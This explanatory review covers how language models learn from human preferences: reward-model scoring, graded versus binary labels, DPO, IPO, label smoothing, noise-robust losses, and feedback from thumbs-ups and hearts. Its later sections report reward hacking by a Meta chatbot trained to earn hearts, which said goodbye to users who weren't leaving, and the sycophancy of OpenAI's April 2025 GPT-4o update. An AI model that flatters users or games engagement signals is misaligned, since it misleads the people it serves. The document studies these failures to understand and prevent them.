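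Score sizes also affect how fast a model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N sampling but can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow. Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if they score above the average, so when the scores are nearly equal, each step changes the model very little. To test this, they took the reward model that defined the correct ranking in their experiment and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. Training with the squeezed scores raised the true reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter language model significantly more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the language model's own answer pairs correctly.

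Training doesn't necessarily need the true gaps between scores. In the first couple of passes through the data, one of the less accurate reward models worked better than even the unsqueezed true reward because it spread the scores further apart. With longer training, the gains from such reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Wide gaps speed up learning even when they are inaccurate, but they need to be accurate when a developer has to trade prompts off against each other.

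### How a grade can make a ranking worse

Another argument for binary verdicts is that finer labels can do harm. Shah and colleagues argue that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting, so asking for a number changes the judgment itself. They are answering the objection that finer labels can't do harm because anyone who dislikes the grades can discard them. They discuss this objection in connection with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no manipulation of data can add information.

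Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) show in *When Less Is More* that discarding the grades from a set of judgments, and keeping only which item was preferred, can improve the ranking. Suppose people compare two items on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with no ties. An analyst can code the grades as 2, 1, −1 and −2 and rank A first if the total is positive, or can reduce every grade to 1 or −1 before adding. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the chance of a wrong ranking falls faster with the binary total, and the ratio of the binary error rate to the graded error rate goes to zero. They prove a similar result for rankings of many items.

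For example, suppose the true gap is 1, so that 73.1% of people choose A, and people use the two strengths equally often whichever item they choose. The signal-to-noise ratio is the squared average verdict divided by the variance of the verdicts, and a higher ratio means fewer comparisons are needed for a reliable ranking.

| | Binary (1, −1) | Graded (2, 1, −1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Average verdict | 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 | 0.462 × 1.5 = 0.693 |
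| Average square | 1 | 2.5 |
| Variance | 1 − 0.462² = 0.786 | 2.5 − 0.693² = 2.020 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Grading raises the average verdict by half but makes the variance more than two and a half times as large, so the graded total needs about 14% more comparisons to be as reliable as the binary one. Similarly, giving a second ballot to a randomly chosen half of the voters in an election would favour neither candidate but would make the result more erratic.

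### What the theorem assumes about grades

In the example, people who chose A were no more likely to say "much better" than people who chose B, even though A really was better. This is a feature of the whole theory. In the version of their model that matches Bradley-Terry, the formula for a gap g and a strength k comes down to

P(A better, by k) = σ(g) × w(k)

P(B better, by k) = (1 − σ(g)) × w(k)

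where w(k) is the share of verdicts that have strength k. Dividing the first line by σ(g), the chance of choosing A at all, leaves w(k), which doesn't depend on g. Someone who chooses A is as likely to call it much better when the two items are almost equal as when they are worlds apart. So the model assumes that grades carry no information about strength, and it follows that adding them up only adds noise. An analyst who knew this would ignore the grades and do just as well as with binary data, which is why the result doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality.

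Xu and colleagues base the model on the observation that large differences are rarer than small ones in three datasets of basketball results, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. But the same pattern would appear if grades tracked the true gap perfectly and most pairs were close. Applied to basketball, their model implies that when the best team in the league beats the worst, its average winning margin is no larger than when it beats an equally good team.

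A slight connection between grade and gap is enough to reverse the result. If the gap is still 1, but 60% of the people who choose A call it much better and 40% of those who choose B say the same of B, the signal-to-noise ratio of the graded total rises from 0.24 to 0.31. That is higher than the binary ratio of 0.27. The two ratios are equal at about 55% and 45%.

Preference data for language models contain evidence of such a connection. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's reward models agreed with annotators most often on held-out pairs graded "significantly better", and that agreement fell steadily as the grades approached "negligibly better". If the grades had been unrelated to the answers, agreement would have been about the same at every grade. Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with three prompts also suggests a connection.

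### Simulations and film ratings

Xu and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated rankings of 10 and 20 items with five strengths of verdict. They tried four ways of linking the true gap to the choice and two patterns of grades, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The binary totals gave the better ranking in every setting. In separate simulations with two items, the binary total did better once the number of comparisons passed a threshold, which was lower for larger gaps. All these data came from the model, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but can't show whether real grades behave this way.

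The test on real data used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. For each pair of popular films, Xu and colleagues took everyone who had given the two films different ratings. They used 70% of these comparisons to predict which film the other 30% would favor, either by adding up the rating differences or by counting how many people rated each film higher. Over 100 random splits, counting was more accurate, with a t-statistic of 18.6. This means the advantage was consistent across many film pairs, but it doesn't show that the advantage was large.

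The test also favoured the binary method because it counted a prediction as correct if it matched which film a held-out viewer rated higher, regardless of the margin. Suppose 60 viewers rate film A one point above film B, and 40 rate B three points above A. The win count favours A by 60 to 40, but the rating differences favour B by 120 points to 60. Predicting A would be correct for 60% of similar held-out viewers, and predicting B for 40%. But a cinema that cares how much its audience enjoys the film might well show B.

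So the theorem is a good reason not to treat grades as amounts and add them up when people use the scale haphazardly. But it covers only whether one simple method can recover a ranking, so it doesn't bear on whether grades can help a developer make trade-offs.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, start from the opposite assumption and reach the opposite conclusion. They put grades on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that, for any pair of responses A and B, the grades average out to the true share of people who prefer A. If that share is 0.8, binary labels are 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, with a variance of 0.16. If annotators can also answer "same", coded as 0.5, the labels might be 1 for 60% and 0.5 for 40%, which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. They prove that finer grades of this kind leave the expected loss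 unchanged and make it easier to learn from a limited number of labels.

To make the assumption more realistic, they suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. A grade then estimates how many people would agree, so an annotator who expects nearly everyone to prefer the corrected text should give both the typo pair and the medical pair the top grade.

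## The case that the loss function misreads the label

An annotator compares two wedding toasts and picks the second. The dataset accurately records one choice by one person. Training turns that record into a target of 1, which means everyone would make the same choice every time. Researchers who blame the loss function think the error occurs at this step, so they keep the binary label and change the formula applied to it.

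### A target that no margin reaches

The Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(m) for a margin m, keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Its gradient shrinks to −0.0067 at a margin of 5 and −0.000045 at 10 but never reaches zero. If training could adjust one pair's margin directly in small steps, the margin would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, gaining about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in training. In DPO with β = 0.1, a gain of 2.3 multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by ten billion.

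*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows why β, the penalty for drift that is supposed to prevent this, can't do so. The best model multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores, so β limits drift as long as the gap is finite. But if everyone prefers A, the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite gap, which stays infinite when divided by any β, however large, so the best model never writes B.

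This can happen even when the preference isn't unanimous. If 80% of people would choose A, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and the data will then show a share of 100%. With one annotator per pair, which is the usual case, the observed share is always 0% or 100%.

A separate reward model gives some protection. Its scores would also have to be infinite to fit the labels perfectly, but developers regularise the model and stop training it early. The scores therefore stay finite, and β still has an effect when reinforcement learning begins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model.

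The argument describes where training would end up if it ran forever and could treat every pair separately. In practice, neither condition quite holds. If a network can't distinguish between 100 similar pairs, and annotators preferred the more formal answer in 80 of them, the best shared margin is ln 4, or 1.39. But large models can memorise individual pairs, so they won't always share a margin this way. Developers also stop after a few passes through the data. For this reason, Im and Li analyse a finite number of training steps in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They find that noisy labels still make models generalise worse, with DPO and with several of its alternatives.

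### A fixed gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what the model earns for writing answers that people prefer. They write the objective as

average of Ψ(p) − β × drift

where p is the chance that people prefer the model's answer to a comparison answer, and Ψ is a function that the developer chooses. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both amount to choosing Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This gives as much credit for raising p from 99% to 99.6% as for raising it from 50% to 73%, and the credit has no upper limit. They propose Ψ(p) = p instead, so that no answer can earn more than 1. They call the method identity preference optimization, or IPO.

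To get a loss for a single pair, let h be the log-ratio gap between the two answers:

h = log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − log[π(B)/π₀(B)]

The DPO margin is β × h. Each recorded choice enters the IPO loss twice. As a win for A over B it has the target 1/β, and as a failure of B to beat A it has the target 0. The average of the two squared errors is

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h²

which is smallest halfway between the targets. Up to a constant, minimising it is the same as minimising

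loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about 148. If the gap exceeds 5, the loss rises and training reduces the gap.

If two possible answers, A and B, start at 50% each and everyone prefers A, DPO ends with A at 100% for every value of β. IPO ends with A at 51% when β is 10, 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1, so the penalty again limits how far the model moves from its starting probabilities.

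Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained a model with three possible answers, a, b and c, on one comparison of each pair. Answer a beat both of the others, and b beat c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on a at every setting of β they tried, while IPO with a strong penalty stayed near its starting point. Their other tests were equally small and none used text, so the experiments confirm the mathematics but don't show that IPO trains better chatbots.

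The fixed gap also has a drawback, because the typo pair and the medical pair both get a target of 5. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO pushes nearly equal answers too far apart and keeps answers with a large real difference too close together.

The loss also measures the gap relative to the starting model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can therefore reach a loss of zero on a pair that the model still ranks wrongly. For example, if the starting model is e^8 times as likely to write the dangerous medical advice as the accurate advice, a gap of 5 leaves the dangerous advice e^3, or about 20, times as likely.

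*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not how far each one drifts. For example, the gap is 5 if the chosen answer becomes 7 times less likely and the rejected one 1,100 times less likely. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

### What label smoothing does

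Label smoothing keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, where ε is a small constant. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed this version in 2023 under the name conservative DPO:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The gradient is now σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. Solving for the margin gives

m = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

At ε = 0.1 the best margin is ln 9, or about 2.2. The DPO margin is β × h, so at β = 0.1 the log-ratio gap h is about 22. That is finite but more than four times IPO's target gap at the same β, and the difference in odds is far larger.

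| Loss, with β = 0.1 | Best margin | Best log-ratio gap | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | none | none | no limit |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 6 trillion |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 3.5 billion |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1 million |
| IPO | 0.50 | 5.0 | 148 |

To match IPO's gap, a developer would have to set ε to about 0.38, which means assuming that nearly four in ten labels are wrong.

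Smoothing limits how certain the model becomes, but ε is the same for every pair, so it carries no information about the strength of each preference. At ε = 0.1, the typo pair and the medical pair both start with a gradient of −0.4, and the loss for each is lowest at a margin of 2.2. If other training data had already brought the medical pair to a margin of 3, smoothing would pull it back toward 2.2.

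### Correcting for wrong labels

Smoothing makes the model less confident, but it doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, try to undo it. They assume that each label has the same known chance ε, below one half, of pointing the wrong way. Write L(m) for the ordinary loss, −log σ(m). Their noise-corrected loss is

loss = [(1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

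Smoothing adds the loss for the opposite label, whereas this formula subtracts it. The subtraction corrects for wrong labels on average. A correct label, which occurs with probability 1 − ε, contributes (1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m). A wrong one, which occurs with probability ε, contributes (1 − ε) L(−m) − ε L(m). When the two are weighted by their probabilities and added, the L(−m) terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε) L(m). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives exactly the loss that error-free labels would have produced.

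For example, in a large group of similar pairs that share one margin, if 80% of people truly prefer A and 10% of the labels are wrong, 74% of the labels will favor A. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that plain DPO's best margin for such a group is ln(q / (1 − q)), where q is the observed share. The same reasoning gives the other rows of the table.

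| Loss, with ε = 0.1 | Effective share choosing A | Best margin |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on error-free labels | 80% | 1.39 |
| Plain DPO on the noisy labels | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothed DPO on the noisy labels | 69.2% | 0.81 |
| Noise-corrected DPO on the noisy labels | 80% | 1.39 |

The errors already pull the margin below its true value, and smoothing pulls it down further. The correction restores it.

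On a single pair, however, the correction makes the endless growth of the margin worse. As the margin grows, the size of the gradient approaches ε / (1 − 2ε) instead of zero. At ε = 0.1 that limit is 0.125, so the margin grows linearly with the number of steps rather than logarithmically. The loss falls without limit, reaching −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at 100.

The formula relies on the mislabelled pairs to limit the margin. If nine correctly labelled pairs and one mislabelled pair share a large margin, each of the nine pushes it up with a force of about 0.125 and the tenth pushes it down with a force of about 1.125, so the forces nearly cancel. But a model that has memorised the ten pairs can move each margin separately, so the forces no longer cancel.

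Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that the trained model's error grows by a factor of at most about 1 / (1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. By that bound, making up for 40% wrong labels takes 25 times as much data. In their experiments on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's chat data, the corrected loss worked better than plain or smoothed DPO when labels were artificially flipped. Developers rarely know the true error rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by testing several values on held-out data.

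### A wrong label is different from a tie

*ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20 to 40%, counting both incorrect and ambiguous preferences. The two kinds of noise call for different treatment. If an annotator misreads the medical pair and picks the dangerous advice, the label is flipped. The pair still has a right answer, so reversing the label would make the pair useful.

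When an annotator has to pick between two wedding toasts with nearly the same wording, neither choice is a mistake, and reversing the label would not improve it. The toasts are tied, so the best margin between their scores is zero.

None of the losses described so far can distinguish a tie from a real preference using one label. Plain DPO widens the margin without limit, smoothing at ε = 0.1 pushes it towards the point at which 90% of people would choose the recorded winner, and IPO pushes towards a gap of 5. The noise correction doesn't help, because the label on a tied pair is equally likely to go either way, and flipping it 10% of the time doesn't change those odds. Across a dataset, the labels on many similar ties would cancel out, provided the model doesn't memorise individual labels.

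### Soft labels and geometric averaging

A soft label gives each pair its own target, p. The cross-entropy loss is then the smoothing formula with p in place of 1 − ε, so the best margin is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for a tie and 0.85 for a 70% majority. Developers can also assign fixed targets to grades such as "slightly better". Soft labels do not treat a split vote as unanimous, but the typo pair and the medical pair both still get targets close to 1.

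Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the soft label differently. In the DPO loss they replace the probability of A with π(A)^p × π(B)^(1−p), a weighted geometric average of the two answers' probabilities, and replace the probability of B with the reverse mixture. They do the same for the starting model. Most of the terms combine, and the result is

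loss = −log σ((2p − 1) × m)

For a tie, 2p − 1 is zero, so the pair has no effect on training. For a unanimous label it is 1, so training is the same as in plain DPO.

The next table compares how hard each loss pushes the margin up. A negative number means that training pulls it back down.

| Soft label p | Cross-entropy, margin 0 | Geometric, margin 0 | Cross-entropy, margin 3 | Geometric, margin 3 |
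|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.003 | 0.06 |

The two losses start out identical. Cross-entropy then moves each pair's margin toward the value that matches its soft label, while geometric averaging keeps widening the margin of every pair that isn't an exact tie, only more slowly when the label is weak. Margins can therefore still grow without limit under geometric averaging, because it uses the soft label only to set how much each pair counts.

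Furuta and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because matching people's choice rates and writing good answers are different goals. Their models generate text by always choosing the most likely next token. A model whose margins match the soft labels exactly may still assign the highest probability to a common, mediocre answer. In their tests, DPO trained with cross-entropy on soft labels was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two plans a judge would prefer, but it generated worse plans than plain DPO did.

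### An early test, and where its labels came from

Furuta and colleagues got that result in 2024, when they trained Google's small PaLM 2-XS model to write step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. They also flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often each trained model's plan beat one written by the larger PaLM 2-L.

| Labels flipped | Plain DPO | DPO with soft cross-entropy | DPO with geometric averaging |
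|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

With 10% of labels flipped, the smoothed method did almost 10 points worse than plain DPO. But it was already 7 points behind with none flipped, so noise doesn't explain most of the gap. The smoothed method also used a separate soft label for each pair, so the table doesn't test smoothing with a single constant.

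Those soft labels came from PaLM 2-L, not from people. Furuta and colleagues showed it both plans, asked which was better, and used the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)", averaged over both orders of presentation. The binary labels for plain DPO came from the same probabilities. PaLM 2-L also judged the results, comparing them with plans it had written. Its judgments matched those of human judges 81.3% of the time on a separate set of 861 comparisons, but a 70% probability from one model may not mean that 70% of people would agree. Furuta and colleagues also did only one training run per setting.

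The choice of β may also explain part of the gap. Plain DPO and the smoothed version both used β = 0.1 on this task. Smoothing stops the margin from growing early, so the smoothed model may have needed a smaller β to move as far from its starting point. The deficit was also much smaller on Anthropic's "helpful" data, where the smoothed method won 83.3% of comparisons and plain DPO won 86.2%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the smoothed method was slightly ahead, with 17.2% against 16.9%. IPO's results varied even more. It beat plain DPO on the "helpful" data with 91.1% but won only 56.2% on the planning task.

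### Smoothing in the 2026 comparisons

Smoothing has done no better in newer experiments with other models and judges. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to summarise Reddit posts after flipping 20 to 40% of the labels. They then had GPT-5.1 compare 800 summaries from each method with those from plain DPO. The results with 20% of labels flipped were as follows.

| Method, against plain DPO | Wins | Ties | Losses |
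|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 10.0% | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| Smoothed DPO | 14.1% | 49.9% | 36.0% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 45.4% | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| Qu and colleagues' method | 61.6% | 24.4% | 14.0% |

The smoothed model's summaries beat plain DPO's only 14% of the time, but half were judged equal. The smoothed model still lost far more often than it won, on the kind of data that smoothing is meant for.

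The algebra suggests that this happens because smoothing allows for label errors a second time, when they are already in the data. If everyone truly prefers A and 40% of the labels are wrong, plain DPO's best shared margin is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Smoothing with ε = 0.4 lowers the effective share of labels favoring A from 60% to 52% and the best margin to 0.08, so the model hardly learns the preference.

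*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a comparison without artificial flips. In 18 of 21 pairings of three models with seven test sets, an automated judge preferred the smoothed version to plain DPO less than half the time. Mathematically, a target of 1 does overstate what one choice shows, but capping every margin at the same value has mostly made the models worse.

### Estimating how far to trust each pair

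Recent methods replace the single constant for the whole dataset with an estimate for each pair. Qu and colleagues train a small second network that gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, based on how much the model's probabilities for the two answers have changed. Because they have no error-free labels to train this network on, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and adjust the weights so that the main model gives the same preference for the reworded prompt.

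With 20% of the summary labels flipped, the network gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On Anthropic's chat data with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so it barely distinguished them. In that setting, the method won 40.6% of comparisons with plain DPO, slightly fewer than the noise-corrected loss at 41.4%. A much simpler rule, which weights each pair by σ(m), did nearly as well as the trained network in several settings, and slightly better with 30% of the summary labels flipped, where it won 61.5% of comparisons and the network won 61.1%.

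Cho and colleagues go further and treat flipped labels and ties separately. They take each pair's current DPO margin, subtract a running average over recent pairs and divide by the running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is right, a very low one that it is flipped, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. The method converts this evidence into three weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix three losses:

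- right: −log σ(m), which widens the margin
- flipped: −log σ(−m), which reverses it
- tie: log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls it towards zero

Training begins with plain DPO because the margins contain no information at first. It applies the corrections more strongly when one of the three weights clearly dominates.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with plain DPO trained on the same data. The next-best method averaged 55.5%. *RE-PO*, another 2026 method that drops the assumption that all labels are equally reliable, averaged 49.2%. PLC-DPO's lowest win rate was 41.2%, so it doesn't always beat plain DPO. Most of these figures come from single training runs with a reward model as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO won 56.8% of comparisons with plain DPO on one set of questions and 61.3% on another, though ROPO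 did nearly as well on the first set, at 56.5%.

The method also worked when Cho and colleagues corrupted the training data. With 30% of labels flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO still beat a plain DPO model trained on uncorrupted data in 61.9% of comparisons. The figure was 56.9% for ROPO and 38.8% for RE-PO. That test had only 80 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. In another test, they replaced 30% of the pairs with exact ties, and PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points.

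It is less clear that the method works by identifying the bad labels. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%. With 5% flipped, the "flipped" weight still made up 26.5% of the total. Some of the untouched labels were probably already wrong, but it would be surprising if a fifth of them were.

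The evidence on ties is weaker still. On a dataset in which several people judged each pair, the average "tie" weight was 0.081 when they were unanimous and 0.100 when most of them called the pair a tie. Removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate on four test sets by 1.4 points, from 59.0% to 57.6%, compared with a drop of 7.4 points from removing the reversal of suspected flips.

Both methods also judge the labels against the model's existing preferences. If the starting model strongly favours the dangerous medical advice, an annotator's correct label contradicts it and looks like a mistake. Plain DPO would give that pair extra weight, whereas PLC-DPO may reverse it. Cho and colleagues recognise that a model could reinforce its own errors this way, and the initial period of plain DPO is partly a safeguard against it. They also found that the "flipped" weights predicted disagreement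 between the labels and an independent reward model fairly well. But a reward model may share the starting model's mistakes, and the labels that correct those shared mistakes are the most important ones not to reverse.

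## The case that the verdict records something else: thumbs-up ratings

Smoothing, noise correction and PLC-DPO all assume that people judge quality and sometimes make mistakes. But someone who gives a thumbs-up because a reply was friendly or agreed with them is accurately reporting that they liked something other than the quality of the answer.

Suppose 2 in 1,000 readers give a thumbs-up to curt advice that stops a tap dripping, and 3 in 1,000 give one to warm advice that doesn't. A reward model that learns these rates exactly is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores the useless advice higher. More data would only increase its confidence in that ranking. A finer scale would record how much more people enjoyed the warm reply, and a noise correction would not change the ranking because it assumes that errors affect all answers equally.

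### When silence counts as a no

Most people never rate anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to add a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers labelled those messages 1 and all others 0, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with cross-entropy to predict the chance of a heart.

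The zeros lump together people who disliked the reply, people who loved it but never use hearts, and people who had already closed the app. If nobody hearts a reply they dislike, then

chance of a heart = chance of liking the reply × chance that someone who likes it adds a heart

Suppose half of readers like a plain explanation and 1 in 500 of those add a heart, so 0.1% of all readers add one. If only a quarter like a farewell message, but 1 in 125 of those add a heart, the rate is 0.2%, and the less popular message gets the higher score. Something like this may have happened at Meta. Users often gave hearts to close a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

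Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to come back. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-ups. This is a correlation, and people who like a product may both give hearts and return.

### What a prediction of 0.5 means

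Only one message in a thousand received a heart, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This has the same effect on the odds of a heart as keeping every message with a heart and only one in 111 of those without.

The odds of a heart go from 1 to 999 up to 1 to 9. In log-odds, that is a rise from −6.9 to −2.2, or 4.7. If the resampling picked messages at random within each group, it added 4.7 to the log-odds of every message, so to get back to the rate in real use one subtracts it again:

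log-odds in use = predicted log-odds − 4.7

| Predicted chance of a heart | Chance in use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

Anyone who read a prediction of 0.5 as "half of users would love this" would overestimate the share by a factor of 56. Best-of-N sampling still picks the same winner, because correcting for the resampling subtracts the same 4.7 from every answer's log-odds and so keeps the answers in order. But resampling also changes the distances between probabilities. Rates of 0.1% and 0.2% in use become 10% and 18%, which matters if the developer adds the predicted probability to other scores.

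### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

The reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. The two messages came from different conversations, so it may have done this partly by recognising the kind of chat in which people give hearts. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions. However, Meta hadn't trained any of the ten directly to earn hearts, and a score that predicts well can stop doing so once a model is trained on it.

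They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the heart score combined with scores from separate reward models for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). They gave the heart score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
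| Hearts per million prompts, roughly | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, so it somewhat overestimated the live gains. Those gains are small in absolute terms, at most 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%.

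Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary, but the gap between two scores can be interpreted. If the drop of 0.25 were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the answer from the version with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time.

The new versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the largest weight on hearts also began signing off with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" when the user wasn't leaving. When one user kept typing gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. They also found that the heart model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of its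 training data barely helped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had run into a similar problem a few months earlier. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic (inclined to flatter users and agree with them). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version.

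The update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and it believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal can weaken the main one even if nobody lowers the main one's weight. When Meta added a weight of 0.3 for hearts to its existing weights of 0.7 and 0.3, helpfulness's share of the total fell from 70% to 54%. OpenAI didn't disclose its weights.

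Before the release, the new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it because the users seemed happy. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups would tend to do well in them whether or not its answers had improved.

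It is unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, which it called an early assessment, it blamed several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal and kept the other changes.

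Later research also gives reason not to blame human feedback alone. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how far answers agreed with the user in three sets of human preference pairs. People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in many of these cases the user was right. There were exceptions, such as a gap of 23.4 points when Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that an automated grader judged invalid.

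*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But neither study used thumbs data from a live product, so their results can't establish what happened to GPT-4o.

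### Why another Meta team kept reactions out of reinforcement learning

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their goal was engagement, so they had every reason to train on users' reactions. They built models to predict hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback and whether the user would carry on chatting within ten minutes. They then decided against using any of these as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because they had found four biases:

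- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, among phrases like "have a good night", so the predictor rewards flattery. The team saw this as the ChatGPT problem again.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the topic.
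- The predictors pay too much attention to how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

Preference pairs largely avoid the problems with topic and earlier mood. Both answers in a pair follow the same conversation, so whatever the conversation adds to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so there is no second score to subtract and the conversation's effect stays in the rating.

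Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. But the project's main reward came from annotators' preferences, so the episode is better evidence against optimizing any learned reward too hard than against thumbs-ups in particular.

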